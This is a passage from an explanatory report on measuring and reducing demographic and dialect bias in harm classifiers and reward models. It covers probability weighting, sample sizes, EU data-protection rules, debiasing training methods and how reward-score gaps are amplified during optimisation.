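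### Weighting by probability

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) works out when guessed groups exaggerate a gap. In its simplest example, a bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority group of their neighbourhood gets rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

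Their theorem splits the error into two parts. The first comes from differences within a group. Members of group A who live in the rich neighbourhood do better than those who don't, and the auditor labels only those who live there "A". The second comes from differences between the groups in the same neighbourhood. If the bank slightly favoured group B within each neighbourhood, the B applicants whom the auditor mislabels as A would raise A's measured rate. In one such example, a true gap of 10 points appears as 46. If the bank instead favoured group A within each neighbourhood, the second part would shrink the measured gap and could offset the first.

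Keeping only the cases where the guess is confident can make the overestimate worse. Chen and colleagues tried this on about 17 million US mortgage applications, where the applicants' self-reported race was available for comparison. Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applications left out from 6.5% to 63%, and it also increased the overestimate. An audit that uses only the tweets most likely to be in AAE could have the same problem, because those tweets also have the most markers.

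Their alternative is to avoid labels and let each case count towards every group in proportion to its probability. With $Z$ for the information behind the guess, such as the marker, the estimated flag rate for group $g$ is

$$\hat\mu(g) = \frac{\sum_i P(G_i = g \mid Z_i)\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_i P(G_i = g \mid Z_i)}$$

In the marker example, each group has 1,000 harmless texts. The marker appears in 600 texts from group A and 50 from group B, and the classifier flags 65 of these 650. The marker is absent from 400 texts from group A and 950 from group B, and the classifier flags 27 of these 1,350. A text with the marker therefore has a 600/650 chance of coming from A, and one without it has a 400/1,350 chance. The weighted number of flags for group A is 65 × 600/650 + 27 × 400/1,350 = 60 + 8 = 68, or 6.8%. The same calculation for group B gives 2.4%, so the method recovers the true gap exactly.

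It works here because the marker is the only thing that matters to the classifier. In general the estimate for each group is off by

$$-\frac{E\big[\text{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[G = g],\, \hat Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(G = g)}$$

which is zero if the flag is unrelated to the group once the marker is known. Real classifiers also react to other dialect features. Say that 74 of the 92 flags fell on group A's texts, 62 with the marker and 12 without. The true gap would be 7.4 − 1.8 = 5.6 points, but the weighted estimate would still be 4.4. In the mortgage data, too, the weighted method gave gaps that were too small.

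Chen and colleagues note that the error vanishes if the guess uses everything the model uses. This should help more with harm classifiers than with loans. A bank knows an applicant's income and credit history, which a guess based on surname and address leaves out, whereas a harm classifier typically uses only the text, which is also available to a dialect estimator. But the estimated probabilities have to be right for the platform being studied. An estimator trained on old tweets may be very inaccurate for product reviews or chatbot prompts, and one that only counts words discards some of the information the classifier uses.

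### Bounds instead of a single number

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor who has two separate datasets, one with the decisions and the proxy (here, the flags and the marker) and the other with the proxy and the group. They prove that, without further assumptions, these datasets can't determine the gap unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the decision. Enlarging the datasets doesn't help, because many different gaps would still fit them equally well.

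The auditor can still calculate which gaps are possible. Among texts with proxy value $z$, the share that both come from group A and get flagged must lie between

$$\max\{0,\; P(\hat Y = 1 \mid z) + P(G = A \mid z) - 1\}$$

and

$$\min\{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid z),\; P(G = A \mid z)\}$$

In the marker example, all 92 flags could have fallen on group A, which would give rates of 9.2% for A and 0% for B. If as many as possible fell on group B, A would still have 15, because 65 flags fell on marked texts and only 50 of B's texts have the marker. The rates would then be 1.5% for A and 7.7% for B. The true gap could be anything from 9.2 points against group A to 6.2 points against group B.

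Ranges this wide will be common in moderation because flags on harmless texts are rare, so either group usually has enough texts to account for nearly all of them. The auditor can narrow the range by assuming that, among texts with the same marker status, the classifier flags group A at least as often as group B. The smallest possible gap then becomes 4.4 points, the same as the weighted estimate. The assumption is plausible for a classifier that gives a whole dialect higher harm scores, but the two datasets can't confirm it.

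Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on 14,903 mortgage applications, with county, income or both as the proxy for race. Every range for the gap between one group and the rest included both the true gap and zero, so the data couldn't show which group had the advantage. A second test, on an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, used genetic variants that correlate strongly with both race and the right dose. This better proxy was enough to show that the algorithm missed more of the Asian patients who needed a high dose. Text may be a better proxy than county and income but a worse one than these variants, depending on how much dialect it contains.

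### How many texts an audit needs

Even with perfect information about the writers, small gaps take many texts to detect. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (the power). For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of harmless texts needed from each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

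Detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 3% takes about 3,800 texts per group. An audit with 400 per group would detect it only about 15% of the time, so finding no gap would be weak evidence that none exists. A larger gap, such as 6.8% against 2.4%, needs only about 350 texts per group. If the auditor assigns a random 20% of the writers to the wrong group, that gap appears smaller and the requirement rises to about 980.

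The formula treats the texts as independent, but posts by the same person are correlated. If each writer contributes ten posts and the flags on one writer's posts have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many texts, or about 7,300 per group instead of 3,800. Recruiting more writers is therefore better than collecting more posts from each.

Measuring gaps between combinations of groups requires many more texts. Five racial groups, two genders and six religions make 60 combinations, and 3,800 texts from each would total 228,000. A random sample would need about 380,000 harmless texts to include 3,800 from a combination that writes 1% of them.

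Testing whether one gap is larger than another is even harder. Suppose the false positive rate is 3% for women who write in AAE, and 2% for men who write in AAE and for both women and men who write in SAE. An auditor would need about 6,900 texts from each of the four combinations of gender and dialect to show that the dialect gap is larger among women. Guessing the writers' gender and dialect makes this harder, because an auditor who guesses each correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 64% of the time.

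Testing many models creates the opposite risk, of finding gaps that aren't there. If 17 models had no gap and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. Mire and colleagues used the Holm correction to address this in their study of 17 reward models. The correction ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no gap) from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/17, the next below 0.05/16, and so on until one fails. The 12 significant drops in accuracy on AAE that they reported passed this stricter test.

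The correction requires larger samples. To detect a gap between 2% and 3% at the strictest step with 80% power, an audit would need about 7,100 texts per group. Without a correction, an audit that compares eight groups in each of 17 models (136 comparisons) should expect about seven false alarms.

### Privacy and the law

Auditors could ask writers which groups they belong to, but many writers have good reasons to object. A list of users by religion or sexual orientation is dangerous if it leaks or if a government demands it. Guessing a writer's group avoids the need to ask, but it is arguably more intrusive, because writers never agreed to it and can't correct a mistake. If an auditor uses a model that can tell from someone's posts that they are gay, others could use the same model to identify gay people. On a pseudonymous platform, collecting names and addresses for an audit would remove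 the protection that many vulnerable users rely on.

Xin and colleagues explain that US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally bars them from recording an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages. Regulators and lenders therefore turned to BISG. These rules don't apply to a platform's harm classifier.

In the EU, companies may process "special categories" of data only on limited grounds. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that probably excludes most harm classifiers and reward models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According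 to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on July 27, 2026.

A company that wants to use the new exception has to show that the processing is strictly necessary, and that the possible bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
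- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

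The first condition matters most for text. Paired tests use invented or rewritten sentences, so a regulator could ask why a company needs to know its users' race when it could rewrite the same posts in two dialects. The company could reasonably answer that a paired test doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly flags what real Black users write. The duty to delete the data could also cause problems, because a company that later retrains its classifier may have to collect the data again to check whether the gap has returned.

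Article 4a permits this work but explicitly does not require it for systems that are not high-risk. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. Academic researchers who neither provide nor deploy the system would need another legal ground, such as the writers' explicit consent.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq reports that they supported making the AI Act easier to apply, but not if that weakened protection for personal data. The underlying privacy rules may also change, since a separate proposal to amend them was still going through the legislative process in July, according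 to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

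## Experiments that change the training

An audit can measure a score gap, but researchers have to run experiments to learn whether different training would remove it, or whether a gap in a reward model's scores carries over to the language model trained with them. In these experiments, they change the training, or optimise something against the scores, and measure the result.

### Adding dialect to a filter's training data

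NSFW-T flags harmless prompts in AAE twice as often as the same prompts in SAE. To find out whether the training data could explain this, Kim and colleagues trained classifiers with the same architecture on their own prompts. They varied the share of SAE in the training data but kept its size fixed. They put a tenth of the prompts, with all their dialect versions, in the test set, so no classifier had seen a test prompt in another dialect. They repeated each training run ten times with different random seeds.

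The test prompts fall into twelve groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English and two labels. When trained only on SAE, the classifier got 95% of the test prompts right on average but only 68% in its worst group. Its false positive rates in the other five varieties differed from the SAE rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When the training data contained equal amounts of all six varieties, accuracy in the worst group rose to 99.95% and the gap in false positive rates disappeared.

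A few dialect prompts in the training set were enough for high accuracy in every group. When the set of about 4,150 prompts was 99% SAE, it contained roughly 42 dialect prompts, or about eight per dialect, and accuracy in the worst group was 99.5%. At 99.5% SAE, with about four prompts per dialect, accuracy in the worst group dropped to 85%.

This test was easy, so it doesn't show that forty posts would fix a platform's own filter. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier only had to learn one model's way of writing dialect. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different sources, and a classifier may be able to tell them apart by style. Accuracy above 99% suggests that the task was much simpler than real moderation.

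Kim and colleagues conclude that lopsided training data causes the dialect penalty, but their experiment shows only that such data can cause one. The classifier they trained on SAE alone caught the same share of harmful prompts in every dialect, while the original NSFW-T caught 16 percentage points more in AAE than in SAE, so something else about the original's training probably contributed.

### Training for the worst group

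Balanced data is hard to collect for a dialect with few written examples, so Kim and colleagues also tried a change to the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, and a group that supplies 0.1% of the examples barely affects that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

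Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice, each group has an importance $q_g$, and the model trains on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. After each batch of examples, the algorithm updates

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta L_g)$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with an importance of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the importance of the second group rises to 0.69 after one update. Real step sizes are much smaller, so the shift takes many batches.

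Kim and colleagues' version of GroupDRO also drew each batch evenly from the twelve groups. To separate the effects of the two changes, they added a setup with balanced batches and the ordinary average loss. The table shows the results at 99.5% SAE, with the standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Training | Accuracy in the worst group | Average gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% (± 19.7) | 5.2 points (± 6.8) |
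| Balanced batches | 90.8% (± 16.6) | 3.0 points (± 5.6) |
| GroupDRO | 91.5% (± 17.2) | 2.9 points (± 5.9) |

Balanced batches account for 6 points of the improvement, and the worst-group objective adds less than one. Kim and colleagues point out that the gain from the worst-group objective is well within the variation between runs. The gain from balanced batches could also be chance, since its standard error is about 8 points if the runs are independent. Kim and colleagues describe the failures as intermittent, meaning that some runs collapse while others come out nearly perfect. A developer who trains a filter once could get either result.

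### What a fairer toxicity classifier costs

Real comments are a harder test. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained the same kind of small language model on 160,000 comments from Jigsaw's dataset and compared ordinary training with GroupDRO and a simpler reweighting. The reweighting gives every comment in group $g$ the weight

$$w = \frac{N}{G\, n_g}$$

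where $N$ is the number of comments, $G$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of the group. With 160,000 comments in 20 groups, a comment from a group of 1,000 would count 8 times and one from a group of 100,000 would count 0.08 times. The groups here are target groups, split by whether the comment is toxic.

In the table, a low BPSN AUC suggests false positives on comments about a group, and a low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives. The error gap is the error rate on comments about the group minus the rate on comments that mention no identity. Both rates include false positives and false negatives.

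| Measure | Ordinary | Reweighted | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| BNSP AUC, women | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Error gap, gay and lesbian people | 16.5 points | 12.6 points | 13.7 points |
| Error gap, Black people | 16.7 points | 22.8 points | 14.7 points |
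| Harmless comments about white people that score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both methods improved BPSN AUC for all eight identities in the study, and both lowered BNSP AUC wherever there was enough data to measure it. The AUC within each group stayed about the same. The new training mostly lowered the scores of comments about a group relative to other comments, and didn't make the classifier better at telling toxic comments about the group from harmless ones. For example, fewer harmless comments about women would score above toxic comments on other subjects, but more abuse of women would score below harmless comments on other subjects.

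The last row of the table shows a side effect that the AUC measures don't detect. Most harmless comments about white people got lower scores after reweighting, but a minority got extremely high ones. For example, the score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A platform that automatically removes anything above 0.9 would delete more harmless comments about white people with either of the "fairer" models than with the ordinary one. The counts are small, since 10.4% is about 19 comments.

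Surana's other main finding is about calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The ordinary model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of only 0.013 over all comments, but by 0.087 for comments about white people and 0.144 for comments about Jewish people. Reweighting raised the gap for comments about white people to about 0.26. GroupDRO made the gaps roughly equal across groups by making the model badly calibrated for all of them.

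Part of the ordinary model's calibration gap is probably due to the small sample. Surana calculated these errors over 15 bands of scores, and only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people. With so few comments in each band, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily show an error of 0.08. The increase after reweighting is too large to explain this way. But Surana's confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which was large in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

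GroupDRO may also have been tested poorly. At the end of training, comments that mention no identity had 83% of the importance, so the model was mostly learning from the majority. This is probably because each batch had only 16 comments, and a rare group can't gain importance from a batch that doesn't include it. Balanced batches avoid this problem.

### Separate thresholds

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can still choose a different cut-off for each target group. Surana searched for the cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.9 that brought each group's error rate closest to the background rate on a validation set, then applied them to the test set. The error gap fell from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments about white people, but grew from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments about Muslims and from 3.6 to 4.7 for comments about women.

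The ordinary model's AUC within comments about white people was 0.76, so the scores of harmless and toxic comments overlapped heavily and no cut-off could separate them. The groups are also so small that a cut-off chosen on one sample may not work well on another.

Passing uncertain cases to human moderators worked better for most groups. When the ordinary model left out the 30% of comments it was least confident about, its overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 0.8% and the gap for women almost disappeared. The gap for white people was still 11 points, because the model was confident about many of its mistakes for that group. With GroupDRO, leaving out the least confident predictions raised the error rate.

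These results are unlikely to carry over unchanged to a different site. When Surana ran the ordinary model on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, its AUC dropped from 0.94 to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

### Correcting the labels instead

All of these methods leave the labels unchanged, so the model still learns any mistakes the annotators made. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared training methods that work around biased data with a method that changes the labels. They used about 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two Twitter collections in which Sap and colleagues had found dialect bias.

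The first method trains two models together. One receives only the suspect features, such as a count of swear words or an estimate of the tweet's dialect, and the other receives the whole text. Since the first model already accounts for what the suspect features can predict, the second gains less from relying on them. The developer then discards the first model. When the suspect features were swear words, the method sharply reduced false positives on tweets that contained them. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false positive rate on tweets with harmless identity words rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

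The second approach removes training examples that look too easy, on the theory that a model can get them right through superficial patterns. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data. In the best case, this lowered the correlation between swear words and the toxic label from 0.67 to 0.58, but models trained on the filtered data still flagged harmless swearing nearly as often as before. Keeping only the easiest examples strengthened the correlation, yet models trained on them produced fewer false positives on tweets with identity words and on tweets with swear words. A correlation in the training data is therefore an unreliable guide to a model's behavior.

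Neither approach solved the dialect problem. The debiased models still flagged tweets by Black authors more often than tweets by white authors.

Zhou and colleagues had more success with relabelling. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, and if a classifier rated the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. A model trained on the new labels showed less dialect and racial bias than the debiased models. They call this a proof of concept, and it depends on accurate translations. If GPT-3 drops an insult, the tweet is wrongly labelled harmless, and the model learns to miss that insult in AAE.

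### Randomising statements of identity

The same idea is easier to apply to reward models, because a developer can add a group signal to an answer without rewriting it. Kumar and colleagues found that statements such as "I am a woman." at the start of an answer could outweigh the answer's quality in a reward model's score. To correct this, they made three extra copies of every training comparison, put a random pair of statements in front of the two answers, and kept the original preference.

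The loss function shows why this should work. Suppose that the better answer leads by $d$ points and that a statement adds $b$ points to whichever answer carries it. If the statement is equally likely to be on either answer, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(d+b) - \log\sigma(d-b)\big]$$

which is smallest when $b = 0$. With a lead of 2 points, a bonus of 1 point raises the average loss from 0.13 to 0.18, so training pushes the bonus towards zero.

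In the experiment, which used Llama 2 7B, the preference between "woman" and "man" shrank to nearly zero, and statements about gender had much less effect on accuracy. The same held for race. Training on random statements about race also made models less sensitive to statements about gender, and vice versa, though training on statements about the same attribute worked better. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed.

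The new models did develop a clear preference for answers with no statement. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as the models being better at ignoring irrelevant information, but a model that ignored the statements would have no preference. The preference is harmless and perhaps useful for a chatbot, whose answers shouldn't claim a race or gender.

Dialect would be harder to randomise. A developer would have to rewrite one answer in each pair in AAE and assume that this didn't change which answer people preferred. The rewrites would also have to be good enough that the model didn't learn to associate AAE with garbled text.

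### Fairness constraints on a reward model

Choi and colleagues build fairness into the objective instead of the data. Their method, FARO, minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss $L$ subject to a limit on how far groups may differ in the model's average probability of preferring the answer that people chose. For demographic parity, with group 1 as the reference, the condition for every other group $i$ is

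$$|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i$$

where $q_i$ is group $i$'s average and $\gamma_i$ is the tolerance. The other two versions apply the same kind of limit within subsets of the comparisons. With ten groups, comparing each one with the reference takes 9 conditions, while comparing every pair would take 45. The saving has a price, because two groups that each differ from the reference by 0.02 in opposite directions differ from each other by 0.04.

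The algorithm turns each limit into a penalty:

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, C_k(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $C_k$ is the amount by which the model exceeds limit $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty for exceeding it. All penalties start at zero. In each round, the algorithm trains a reward model with the current penalties, measures the gaps, then raises the penalty for every limit the model exceeded and lowers it for every limit the model stayed below. If the tolerance is 0.02, the gap is 0.07 and the step size is 10, the penalty rises by 0.5. The final model averages the weights from all the rounds.

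Choi and colleagues trained reward models this way on PRISM, the preference dataset with detailed information about its participants. They then used the rewards to choose answers in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping. Some of its questions give enough information to answer, but for the ambiguous ones the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table compares the original language models with the demographic parity version of FARO.

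| Language model | Bias on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 → 6.8 | 63.9% → 63.2% | 83.2% → 83.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 → 9.2 | 42.1% → 46.6% | 71.9% → 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 → 9.1 | 59.0% → 59.2% | 74.1% → 75.1% |

The cost in accuracy was small. The largest loss, across all three constraints and all three models, was 1.9 percentage points.

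It is less clear that the constraints produced the improvement. The comparison is with language models that had no training on PRISM, so an ordinary reward model trained on the same data might also have reduced the bias. Choi and colleagues compare constrained and unconstrained models on US employment records. The demographic parity constraint cut the gap from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%, a change within the margin of error. This result supports the algorithm, but the task was to predict employment from survey data, not to rate text.

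### From a reward gap to a language model

Language models usually train on a reward with a penalty for moving away from where they started. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

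To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this in place of $r$ in the objective. The terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

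$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is another KL divergence, this time from $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. (The rearranged formula for $r$ is also the source of the DPO score, which leaves out $\beta$ and the term that depends only on the prompt.)

At the optimum, then, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. For two answers to the same prompt,

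$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give an SAE answer and an AAE version of it, and the reward model scores the SAE answer 0.2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of SAE to AAE answers becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, so the SAE share rises from 50% to 88%. If the starting model gave the AAE version only 10% of the time, the AAE share would fall to 1.5%. With $\beta = 1$ and even starting odds, the same score gap produces a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.

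Whether a reward gap is small or large therefore depends on $\beta$. The formula describes the end point of training, and developers normally stop before they reach it. The direction is the same whether or not they reach it, and a modest average preference in the scores can become a near-total one in the answers.

Choi and colleagues prove that a language model trained on their constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained reward, apart from a small margin. But a reward model can satisfy their version of demographic parity and still take 0.2 points off every AAE answer, and training would then turn even odds of an AAE answer into 7.4 to 1 against. They also prove that training can worsen fairness by at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. This bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.5, because it is then at least 1, the largest possible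 gap between two probabilities.

### When scores cross prompts

Adding the same offset to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change this optimum. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$ multiplies both $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, so the factor cancels.

The offset does matter when a developer trains only on the prompt-and-answer pairs that score above a fixed cut-off. Suppose the scores for SAE prompts have a standard deviation of 1 and the cut-off is 1 point above their mean, so 16% of the SAE pairs pass. If the scores for AAE prompts are 0.5 points lower but otherwise the same, only 7% of the AAE pairs pass. The training set then contains less than half as much AAE as it would without the offset. Keeping the best answers to each prompt, instead of the best pairs overall, avoids the problem.

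Harm classifiers can do similar damage when developers use them to reduce a language model's toxic output. In an early example, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One method trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments only. Another generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic. The third, PPLM, steered the choice of each word with a toxicity classifier, and the fourth, GeDi, did so with a second language model. All four methods used Jigsaw's labelled comments as training data.

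The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority groups. The untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE tweets as on their white-aligned equivalents. That ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength.

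Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the untreated model's. Every method reduced toxicity but lowered text quality more in AAE. When workers judged which continuation stayed on topic better, they chose GeDi's only half as often for AAE tweets as for white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues blame the biased labels in the training data. This is plausible because all four methods depend on those labels, but the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Some of the damage could come from the shift from news comments to tweets, since news comments differ more from AAE tweets than from white-aligned tweets, regardless of the labels. Only the first method changed the language model's own weights, so the other three results show the effects of steering rather than what a model learns from training.

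### Pictures optimised for a higher score

Images provide the clearest demonstration that optimising a score can change who appears in the output. An image generator starts from random noise, and Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted that noise in small steps to raise the reward model's score, leaving the generator itself unchanged:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_\varepsilon R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

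Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $G$ the generator, $p$ the prompt and $R$ the reward model. This puts the same kind of pressure on the output as training does, although it isn't training in the usual sense.

In the experiment on race and gender, the prompts specified only the person's occupation. The researchers first searched for noise that made the generator produce, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt for a photo of a doctor. They then optimised the picture for a higher score and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed.

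After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people appeared to show white people. Pictures of white people overwhelmingly still appeared to show white people. ImageReward also made more than 39% of the women look male, and CLIP made more than 26% look male.

One possible explanation is that the search had found unusual noise, and moving away from it in any direction would return the generator to its default, which might be a white doctor. The researchers tested this indirectly by optimising for a lower score. Pictures of Black, Latino and Asian people then kept their apparent race more often, and optimising for lower HPS and ImageReward scores turned some others into pictures of Black people. The direction of the change therefore depended on the score, which is consistent with the results for matched pictures, where HPS and ImageReward gave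 white people the highest scores.

The researchers identified race by comparing each picture's CLIP representation with averages for photographs of people who had stated their race. CLIP was also one of the reward models, and HPS is a modified version of it, so the tool used to identify race is closely related to models it helped evaluate. Human judgments of even a few hundred pictures would have made the percentages easier to trust.

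A second experiment used prompts that specified the person's gender. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of pictures that a separate classifier rated as unsafe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In some examples, people lost their clothes during optimisation even though the prompts described ordinary activities such as holding a phone. PickScore was not designed to reward nudity. Presumably the people whose choices trained it tended to prefer such pictures, and optimisation amplified that preference much more than choosing between a few pictures would.

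### Preference training and covert prejudice

For text, the most direct test would be to train a language model using a reward model with a known dialect gap, then count how often the language model answers in each dialect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) instead examined whether preference training removes prejudice that a language model already has.

They measured covert prejudice by asking a model to complete sentences about an unnamed speaker, such as "A person who says ... is", with a tweet in AAE or SAE in the gap. For each trait $t$, the association score is the average over pairs of tweets of

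$$\log \frac{p(t \mid \text{AAE tweet})}{p(t \mid \text{SAE tweet})}$$

If a model assigns "brilliant" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE tweet and 0.3% after the SAE tweet, that pair contributes −0.41 to the score. A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAE speakers.

Before preference training, Llama 3 8B associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. The researchers then trained it on Anthropic's preference data about helpful and harmless answers, using DPO and ORPO, which learn directly from the preferences, and RLOO, which uses a separate reward model. The pattern remained after training with each method. DPO shifted the average trait by 0.175 towards AAE, which multiplies its relative probability by about 1.2, but the traits stayed in much the same order. The shift was only 0.053 when the model had first been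 trained on 100,000 instruction-following examples. Mistral, another base model, started with a different pattern and also kept it.

Job associations were just as persistent. When the AAE and SAE tweets differed in content, nearly every model associated AAE with less prestigious jobs, both before and after training. The difference in content could explain part of this association.

The researchers also translated about 75,000 of the comparisons into AAE with GPT-3.5 Turbo, in case the model just needed more exposure to the dialect. The associations changed, but the overall pattern remained. This is expected, because both answers in a translated comparison are in AAE, so any penalty on the dialect cancels out in the loss and training does not push the model to remove it.

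Barnhart and colleagues conclude that current preference training does not adequately remove covert prejudice. Their experiments were fairly small, training a limited set of added weights, mostly for a single pass through the data. Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama 3, which had much more training, showed a flatter pattern but associated nearly all traits with SAE. The preference data are probably a bigger limitation than the amount of training. The formula for the optimum implies that a language model's relative preference for two completions changes only if the reward scores them differently, and comparisons between helpful and unhelpful answers rarely concern what sort of person writes in AAE.
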